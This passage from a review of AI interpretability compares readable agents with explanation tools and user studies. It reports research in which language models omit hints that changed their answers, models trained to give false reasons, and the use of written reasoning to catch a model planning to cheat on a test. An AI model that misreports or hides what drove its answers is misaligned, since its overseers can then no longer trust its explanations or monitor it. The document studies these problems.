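The simple agents' successes depend heavily on their inputs. Kohler and colleagues' Atari policies received lists of object positions instead of screen images, and so did VIPER's Pong tree. The maze agent gets exact coordinates. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets made from images or other non-tabular sources when it was unclear whether tabular methods suited them. In each case, someone had already turned the problem into a set of numbers with known meanings. Rudin and colleagues find it almost magical that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets, and Rudin's argument about large sets of equally good models may explain why. But we can infer little from these results about a robot that has to work from camera images. A concept bottleneck can turn such images into named inputs, but people can then read only the part of the agent that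 uses those inputs.

Simple agents give up much more performance in open-ended language work. No known rule-based agent competes with large language models at answering arbitrary questions, drafting contracts or carrying out instructions in ordinary English. A customer who writes "cancel it unless it's already left the warehouse" has given a simple rule, but "it" may refer to an order mentioned three messages earlier, and people can express the same request in countless ways. A rule needs an input such as "the customer wants to cancel order 4417", and most of the difficulty lies in working out that input from the conversation. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, similarly argues that the trade-off between accuracy and readability need not arise with tabular data, unlike with images or language. Large networks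 with readable parts are a partial alternative for language, but they are less capable or need more computing power.

### Costs besides reward

A readable agent can match an opaque one's reward but take more resources to build, including computing time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a method that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree-learning program. It produced smaller trees with similar, slightly lower accuracy. The extra time is often manageable because small models train quickly to begin with. Liyanage and Thayasivam's EBM took four minutes to train on the income data, and better settings cut that to 26 seconds without reducing its accuracy.

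Expert labour is harder to reduce. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, built an additive model in which a separate small network handles each factor, such as a driver's age, and each chosen pair of factors. It predicted better than the other methods in most of their tests on artificial and real insurance data. But they first had to define "interpretable" for insurance, and settled on six requirements. These include transparency requirements, such as an exact account of each factor's effect, and practical ones, such as smooth curves or predictions that only rise as a certain factor rises. Laub and colleagues expect specialists in each field to set their own requirements, so a hospital couldn't simply reuse the insurers' list.

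The models that Zapata Gonzalez proposes need even more knowledge. Someone has to draw a diagram of which variables cause which others, using expert knowledge, a program that looks for causes in data, or both, and no test can confirm that the diagram is exactly right. The developer then trains a readable model for each variable that has causes in the diagram, using only its direct causes as inputs.

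Leaving out inputs that aren't causes can lower accuracy on ordinary test data, but that loss may be worth accepting. For example, if the delivery robot's warning lamp is more reliable than its obstacle sensor, a model that predicts collisions without using the lamp will do slightly worse on the records but will keep working when the bulb burns out. A benchmark whose test cases resemble the training data measures the loss in accuracy but not this benefit.

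Expert work can also improve accuracy enough to justify the effort, as Rudin says it did when power engineers read her team's manhole models, but it takes time from people who understand the subject. Tabular foundation models reduce the need for some of this work, because they can make predictions from a new table without training on it. TabArena's rankings list training time and prediction time next to accuracy, but not the hours people spent choosing and preparing the inputs.

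## How faithful explanations of opaque agents are

When no readable agent performs well enough, developers have to rely on explanations of an opaque one. Researchers can't check those explanations by reading the network, so they change the agent's surroundings and see whether it reacts as the explanation predicted, or train a model on a known rule and see whether an explanation tool finds it.

### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

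Saliency maps are a popular way to explain agents that play video games from screen images. One way to make a map is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the network's outputs change, and colour the patch more strongly the more they change. People then infer the agent's strategy from the coloured areas. In Breakout, for example, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If a map highlights a tunnel through the wall, people might conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

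In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested three claims of this kind. They used versions of Atari games in which they could change parts of the game itself, such as the position of the bricks, instead of blurring pixels.

In Breakout, researchers moved the bricks sideways, which also moved the tunnel. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

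The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, so the score display affected its play. But the highlight on the score stayed much the same while performance fell by different amounts. Correlations between the change in the highlight and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27.

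The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies had seemed to light up on the maps as they approached during the game. Across 1,000 frames, the researchers found only weak correlations between distance and highlighting, and these differed in direction from one enemy to another. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the maps.

Only the claim that the score display matters held up. These results count more against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The network may respond differently when a tunnel is on the left, and if so, a map that changes with the tunnel's position is accurate. A map shows where changing the pixels changes the output, and the claim that the agent aims at tunnels goes well beyond that.

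Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. In 11 papers about agents, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on these maps. Forty of them were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment.

### What attribution scores can't reveal

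A simpler check had already exposed problems with saliency maps for image classifiers. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the maps again. A map that describes what the network learned should change completely, but some methods produced nearly the same map, largely tracing the edges of objects in the picture. Other methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, not that people interpret it correctly.

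Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

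SHAP, a widely used tool for computing Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages the output's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

The problem appears in an invented example where three controllers set a robot's braking force from its speed alone. The robot is moving at 0.5, and the baseline is a speed of 0.

| Controller | Force at speed 0 | Force at 0.25 | Force at 0.5 (now) | Force at 0.6 | Score for speed |
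|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a single input, completeness fixes the score at the force now minus the force at the baseline, which is 0.5 for all three. But if the robot speeds up slightly, A brakes harder, B brakes less and C doesn't change. An engineer can't tell from the score which of these will happen. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because each input can have its own curve like these. Two controllers can also behave identically near the current speed but have different scores because they differ at the baseline.

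The theorem compares using such scores with guessing. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "the force rises" with probability p is right about controllers whose force rises with probability p and about those whose force falls with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no way of reading the scores can guarantee a total above 1 across all the models in question.

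The theorem needs three assumptions. The input must vary continuously around its current value, or at least take more than a few values. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. And the family of models must be flexible enough to include models that behave the same way near the current input but in many different ways elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The braking robot from the first section has only yes/no inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

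Some uses of attribution aren't affected. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and the gradient is exact for very small changes. A user who knows more about how training shapes the model may also do better than guessing, because the theorem concerns the worst case. However, the researchers also found that errors are frequent in the average case, both in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

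The scores correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, as they were designed to, but using them for other purposes can lead to mistakes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow. Running the model with and without each requirement would have shown directly whether it had an effect.

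### Rebuilding a model's predictions

Different explanation tools often identify different inputs as most important for the same decision. This doesn't always mean one of them is wrong, as the different LIME scores for the braking robot showed, but users still need a way to choose between tools.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose choosing by how well an explanation lets them rebuild the model's predictions. For SHAP, the method works like this:

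1. Compute the scores for many training cases.
2. For each input, draw a curve showing its average score at each value.
3. For a new case, read the value off each curve and add the results, plus a constant.
4. Compare this sum with the opaque model's output or with the true outcome.

The researchers tried this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of opaque model. The table includes partial dependence, which sets an input to each value in turn and records the model's average prediction. As in the EBM comparison, AUC measures how well a predictor ranks positive cases above negative ones. The last column gives R² against the opaque model's outputs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting their average.

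| Predictor | AUC for the true outcome | R² with the opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The gap between the opaque model and the SHAP version is only 0.022, so the SHAP curves contain most of the information needed to rank these cases. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between inputs, which separate curves leave out.

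The small gap is much weaker evidence that SHAP describes the opaque model correctly. A linear model that never used the opaque model reached 0.883, so most of the score can come from the data alone. The SHAP version also matches the opaque model's own outputs less closely, missing about a fifth of their variation. In another test, the researchers drew curves directly from the model's predictions, without any explanation, and rescaled all the curves to fit as well as possible. The curves drawn without an explanation reached an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP.

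The braking robot, which responds only to the lamp and its speed, shows why even a very good match would not prove an explanation correct. Partial dependence correctly gives those two inputs equal effects and the obstacle reading none. The predictor rebuilt from these effects, lamp/2 + speed/2 − 1/4, still has an R² of only 2/3 on the records because, like LIME's formula, it can only add up separate effects. Replacing "lamp" with "obstacle" in the formula makes the explanation wrong but leaves the R² at exactly 2/3, because the two readings always match in the records.

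The test does detect some bad explanations. When the researchers shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average. Some established measures of explanation quality did not reliably detect this kind of damage. One missed the shuffled values, and two others, which favour simple explanations, scored the damaged versions as better.

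### Rules hidden in language models

Researchers rarely know the right explanation of a real network, so for *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose rules and trained networks to follow them. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model with two billion parameters. Each copy read ten facts, for example about a car, and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy it. The answer depended on a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

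A third of the models also learned to give their true reasons, a third to give no reasons, and a third to give false reasons, which always named facts that the tree ignored.

To test whether a tool helps, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten questions with the model's answers, along with the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 wrote its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 new questions. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's answers matched the model's.

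| Information besides the ten answers | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

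Asking a model for its reasons was the best method when the reasons it gave were true, but slightly worse than having no explanation when they were false. Relevance patching helped in all three cases, by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Tools for finding features or circuits inside the network made little difference or were slightly worse than no explanation.

Relevance patching helped more with finding the right facts than with predicting answers. For models that gave no reasons, it raised the score for finding facts, which penalises both missed and wrongly named ones, from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. But the deepest trees used four facts and up to fifteen separate thresholds or categories, and ten examples were too few to recover those thresholds and categories. Even with relevance patching, predictions for these trees were right only 61 per cent of the time. So an explanation can be largely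 right about what a decision depends on without letting anyone predict the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most tools failed. A tool might always give a car's horsepower a high score, whether or not the hidden rule uses horsepower. For one such tool, which reads a network's intermediate layers as if they were its final output, which fact was being scored accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that fact accounted for only a further 2 per cent. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the fact accounted for about 56 per cent.

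Simpler methods can achieve some of the same gains. A program given only the ten answers and the fact that the rule was a decision tree was right 76 to 79 per cent of the time. With three example answers instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the model gave no reasons or false ones. Its lead shrank as the number of examples grew, so an auditor who can run a model many times has less need of the tool.

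The researchers argue that these models should be easier to explain than real ones, because the rules are short and the facts have clear labels. The point about labels is fair, but the experiment may put some tools at a disadvantage. The autoencoders came from an existing collection for the original model, so they may have no features for rules that the researchers added later. Autoencoders could more easily find behaviour that a network learned in its original training.

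### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal values into simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of internal values, and a strength that varies with the input. Developers usually judge an autoencoder by how closely the sum of its features reproduces the original values.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that standard on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created 3,200 known features, mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four autoencoder designs to separate them. In the version closest to real networks, where some features are much more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones.

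The fourth design, TopK, which allows the same number of active features for every input, found 43 per cent of the features. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while another design found 3 out of 3,200. So autoencoders can find the right features under favourable conditions, but a close reconstruction doesn't show that they have.

Nobody knows the right features for real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues trained comparison autoencoders in which one part stayed random or close to its random starting values. That part was either the set of directions or the component that determines when each feature is active. The table compares these autoencoders with fully trained ones. Higher scores are better.

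| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the internal values | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. They don't prove that the learned features are meaningless, because the rest of each comparison autoencoder still learned from data, and some of its more than 70,000 random directions will happen to be useful. The last test is particularly awkward for defenders of autoencoders, because it involves changing the features and observing the result. A researcher who claims that a particular feature controls a behaviour should show that it does so better than features from a partly random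 autoencoder.

Madsen and colleagues, whose company sells an alternative, add that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. They also object that a probe, a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's internal values, can be perfectly accurate even if the network never uses that information.

### What language models write about their reasoning

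Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This looks like the most direct explanation, since the model produces it itself. Researchers can test whether the reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when the prompt adds that the user believes the answer is C. The hint changed the answer, so a faithful explanation would mention it.

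In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, information hidden in the question's metadata, and details of how an automatic grader works. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

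These percentages depend heavily on who does the scoring. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases:

- A search for explicit mentions of the hint counted 74.4 per cent as faithful.
- Adding a panel of language models to catch less obvious mentions raised this to 82.6 per cent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint played a real part in the written reasoning, counted 69.7 per cent.

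For one model, the results differed by more than 30 percentage points. The two studies scored the answers differently, so the rise from 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9 per cent for its newer relative is not a measure of progress. Young's tests also leave out the leading closed models of 2026.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a user's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases but hints that relied on consistency in only 35.5 per cent. Young also describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) adds that faithfulness varies with where and how the cue reaches the model.

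People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the working but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, but part of the gap may simply be because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the working.

The hint test can catch one kind of false account, but a model may mention the hint and still leave out something else that affected its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried another test, cutting the model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text. The effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

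### Matching the tool to the question

Defenders of explanation tools can reply that many of these failures come from using a tool for the wrong purpose. The gradient can't predict what will happen after a large change, but it helped to find the hidden rules in Pando. Similarly, Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour even when it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, its supervisors have good reason to investigate, even if it has left other things out.

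The table sorts the tools by the question each is best suited to.

| Question | Suitable tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input are worth testing? | Saliency map or relevance patching | How the agent uses them |
| How does the output respond to a tiny change in an input? | Gradient | The effect of larger changes |
| How can the difference from a baseline be divided among the inputs? | Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | Whether raising an input would raise the output |
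| How much of the model can separate curves for each input reproduce? | Rebuilt predictor | Which of several correlated inputs the model uses |
| Do the network's internal values contain a piece of information? | Probe | Whether the network uses it |
| Which patterns inside the network might be meaningful? | Sparse autoencoder | Whether the network computes with them |
| Which considerations did the model mention? | Written reasoning | What it left out |
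| Does changing this input change the action in these situations? | Direct intervention | Other situations |

This reply is reasonable, but it requires the user to know what each tool measures. The clinical-trial study, though written by specialists, drew a stronger conclusion from a score of zero than the score could support.

Direct intervention is the most dependable of these tools because it measures the effect itself instead of estimating it from something else. It can also provide evidence that an input rarely matters. Suppose an engineer switches the obstacle reading on or off in 300 randomly chosen situations and the robot's action never changes. If the reading mattered in 1 per cent or more of such situations, the chance of seeing no change in 300 trials would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The engineer can therefore be fairly confident that the reading matters in fewer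 than 1 per cent of them.

The experiment still has to change only what the engineer means to change. Atrey and colleagues warn that moving a player's figure to test its reaction to one enemy also changes its distance from everything else on the screen. Developers can also build a model that makes explanation tools give misleading results, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer shouldn't rely on a single tool. The 300 trials cover only the kinds of situation the engineer sampled. If the warning lamp worked in all of them, they give no guarantee about what the robot will do when the bulb burns out.

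## Whether people understand simple agents better

Neither a short rule nor a faithful explanation helps someone who can't follow it. People who favour readable agents expect that anyone who sees the rules will predict the agent's behaviour better and catch more of its mistakes, and people who favour post hoc tools expect much the same from a good explanation. Researchers have tested these expectations by showing models to people and measuring what they do next.

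### Apartment prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants could see those numbers.

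In the first experiment, the researchers split 1,250 participants about evenly among the four combinations and a fifth group with no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary ones, so any difference between the model groups on those apartments had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, as supporters of small readable models would expect. But people who could see all eight amounts were worst, behind even those who saw no amounts. The researchers noticed this second result only when they went back over the data, though it also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people.

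Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature one. Both groups would have done better, on average, if they had copied their model's predictions exactly.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about any model. The researchers then measured how far the model's prediction moved them:

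weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

For example, someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average weight didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one. Labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" also made no significant difference.

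### How a visible formula can hide a mistake

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. To exploit this flaw, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000, which made it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed how much each bathroom added.

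Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the strange layout. People with the formula had also just worked out the model's high prediction, which may have pulled up their own estimate. People without the formula seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower prediction. That mistake may have kept their own estimate lower too, and so helped them correct the model.

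The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the question about what the model would predict. People who saw the formula still corrected the mistake less, so the number they had worked out to answer that question can't fully explain the effect. The visible formula no longer made a significant difference among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which supports the idea that the numbers had distracted people. The formula also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, where people had looked at each apartment and made their own estimate first.

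A wrong prediction misled people even when they couldn't see the formula. The test included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. People with a model estimated the apartment's price less accurately, on average, than people without one, and those who could see the formula did worse than those who couldn't.

However, the researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the formula, and they say this would have been harder with an opaque model. They had time to consider what the formula would do with strange inputs, while the participants worked through one apartment after another. A readable policy may therefore be more useful to an engineer who checks it before deployment than to an operator who has to judge its decisions in real time. The experiments don't test this directly, since they used one linear formula and no experts.

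Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared simple and opaque models in two public policy settings. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and name its most important feature, and asked them how well they thought they understood it. The opaque models could be as easy to understand as the simple ones. One possible reason, as in the apartment experiments, is that extra information about a model confused people.

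### The same driving rules in four formats

A person supervising an agent has to follow a series of actions, but few researchers have tested whether explanations help. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) tested readable rules on 231 people, using a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched short clips of the car and answered four questions, each time choosing its next sequence of actions from five options. They then answered the same questions again with the car's policy in front of them. One group saw the policy as a decision tree, one as a program of if-else statements, one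 as text generated from a template, and one as a simplified, indented version of that text. All four versions came from the same tree, so the study compares ways of presenting a single policy.

The researchers scored each answer +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, then multiplied that by the participant's confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Someone who was wrong with confidence 0.6 and then right with confidence 0.8 gained 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question.

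People did best with the tree. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the researchers estimated that the tree led to a little more than one extra correct answer out of four, compared with either kind of text. On the confidence-weighted score, the tree beat the simplified text by about 2.5 points, and the program beat the simplified text by 1.4. One likely reason for the tree's advantage is that it shows readers which rules they can skip, while with text they have to work that out.

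People rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, they would have recommended a format that helped people less. The best format also depended on the reader. The simplified text compared better with the tree and the program among people with little computer science experience. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

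Everyone in this study saw readable rules, so it can't show whether a tree works better than a saliency map or a list of attribution scores.

### Guessing what an agent is trying to do

Towers and colleagues tested post hoc explanations, including a saliency map. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and then ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing lives as fast as possible. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation. For each question, they saw a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent, and chose that agent's goal from the four. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

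| What people saw | Correct goal | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those answers | Average self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| A forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
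| A saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With the saliency map, people did no better than guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Five of the 100 got three or four questions right, the number expected by chance, compared with 44 who did so with the videos. More than half of the forecast's advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to die, the only one with negative rewards. People recognised that agent's goal 50.5 per cent of the time.

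This was a hard test for the saliency map, which shows what influenced a single action and isn't designed to reveal a long-term goal. Towers and colleagues reply that someone debugging an agent needs to know both what influenced an action and what the long-term goal is. More worryingly, people were confident in nearly half of their answers with the map, although those answers were right only 24 per cent of the time. They also said they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the videos, but they were right about half as often with the description.

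The videos worked best even though they only show what the agent did in a similar situation, not how the network calculates its actions. People may therefore learn more about an agent's goal from watching its behaviour than from rules or attribution scores. The study had no group that saw a tree or a program, so the comparison with rules is still missing.

### Short rules about inputs nobody can name

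A tree can also be short and still tell its readers very little. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied networks that play Ms. Pac-Man from screen images into decision trees. A neural network first reduced the images to 16 numbers, and the trees used those numbers as inputs. One path through a tree says:

- If feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, take action 7.

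Anyone can follow this rule, but it doesn't show whether the agent is chasing a pill or running from a ghost. The researchers also had a language model describe the tree's decisions. For this decision, it wrote that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs.

Qian and colleagues used the same method on LunarLander, where the inputs are physical quantities. One path there amounts to this:

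- If the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its turning speed is at most 0.02, fire the main engine.

Both rules compare a few numbers with thresholds and end in an action, but readers can check only the second against what they know about landing. With the second rule, an engineer can ask what happens if the speed sensor fails. To ask a useful question about feature 13, anyone would first have to find out what it responds to, which means explaining the network that produces it.

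Qian and colleagues tested a Ms. Pac-Man tree on 50 people, who received feature values for four situations, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in it. The prediction task measures whether people can follow a tree, which they could do just as well if the features were random numbers. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tree helped more than another explanation would have. The trees printed in the paper are also only three levels deep, while performance was measured with the full, larger trees, so people who read the printed version haven't read the policy that earned the score.

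Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, propose measuring how well people understand a model's inputs before building the model. They give the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" are too low. Most people know what income is, but an applicant can't tell what the bank means by "character" or how to improve it.

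The researchers used data from 1,440 people to develop and check a questionnaire with eight questions for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones. It covers whether people understand what an input means, how it is measured, and why it might help predict the outcome.

In a follow-up, *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scores to choose a model's inputs. They took the ten inputs that best predicted the outcome and kept the five that people found easiest to understand. They compared the resulting models with ones that used the five best predictors. On two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about signs of smoking, accuracy remained high. The researchers thought the new explanations looked easier to understand, but they haven't yet tested them on users.

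The questionnaire measures how well people think they understand an input. The driving and Ms. Pac-Man studies both found that such ratings can be a poor guide to what people can do. For example, someone may feel sure they understand "income" without knowing whether the bank counts it before or after tax. The scores are still useful for finding inputs that people know they don't understand, such as "feature 13".

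### How much size and form can predict

Size and form affect understanding. People predicted the output of a visible formula better when it had two features than when it had eight, and they predicted the car better from a tree than from text containing the same rules. Kohler and colleagues also cite earlier user studies that support the common belief that trees are easier to understand than linear formulas or neural networks. But they use running time and program size in place of user studies of their own, and these measures don't reflect whether an input is meaningful to people, since renaming "falling speed" as "feature 13" leaves the program almost the same size and just as fast.

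A developer can therefore use size to reject policies that are too large for anyone to read. A policy that passes this test may still confuse readers, and even people who can predict its actions may not notice when it is wrong.

A better experiment would give one group a tree, a second group attribution scores and a third group no explanation. The trees and scores would need to use inputs that people understand, and the agents should perform equally well. Several recent studies contain parts of this design:

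- *CausalXRL* (2026) randomly assigned people to a control or an experimental group and asked them to predict what would happen a few steps later.
- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked 70 people to find the cause of an agent's failure. Of these, 37 received explanations and 33 didn't.
- *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) gave people a readable additive model, paid them for accurate predictions, and then tested separately whether they understood the model and could identify errors.

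The wording of the questions matters too. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) suggests asking people to predict several actions ahead, or to say which action the agent considers worst. It notes that if people have to predict the next action, the explanation can't mention it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) told participants to give the agent's next move "according to the explanation". People can answer that question correctly even if the explanation is false, so researchers also need to compare the answers with what the agent does.

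The choice of situations matters just as much, because a good agent usually does the sensible thing. If an agent acts sensibly in 95 of 100 test situations, a participant who ignores the explanation and always picks the sensible action will be right 95 per cent of the time. Someone who believes that the robot from the first section brakes for obstacles will predict every recorded decision correctly. Only a test with the warning lamp switched off would show whether that person understands the robot.

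Most of these tests also concern single decisions, only one of the two senses of simulatability that Lipton separates. To test whether people understand a whole policy, researchers could give them the tree and ask them to find, within an hour, a situation in which it does something dangerous. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did something similar when they read their own formula and thought of an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.
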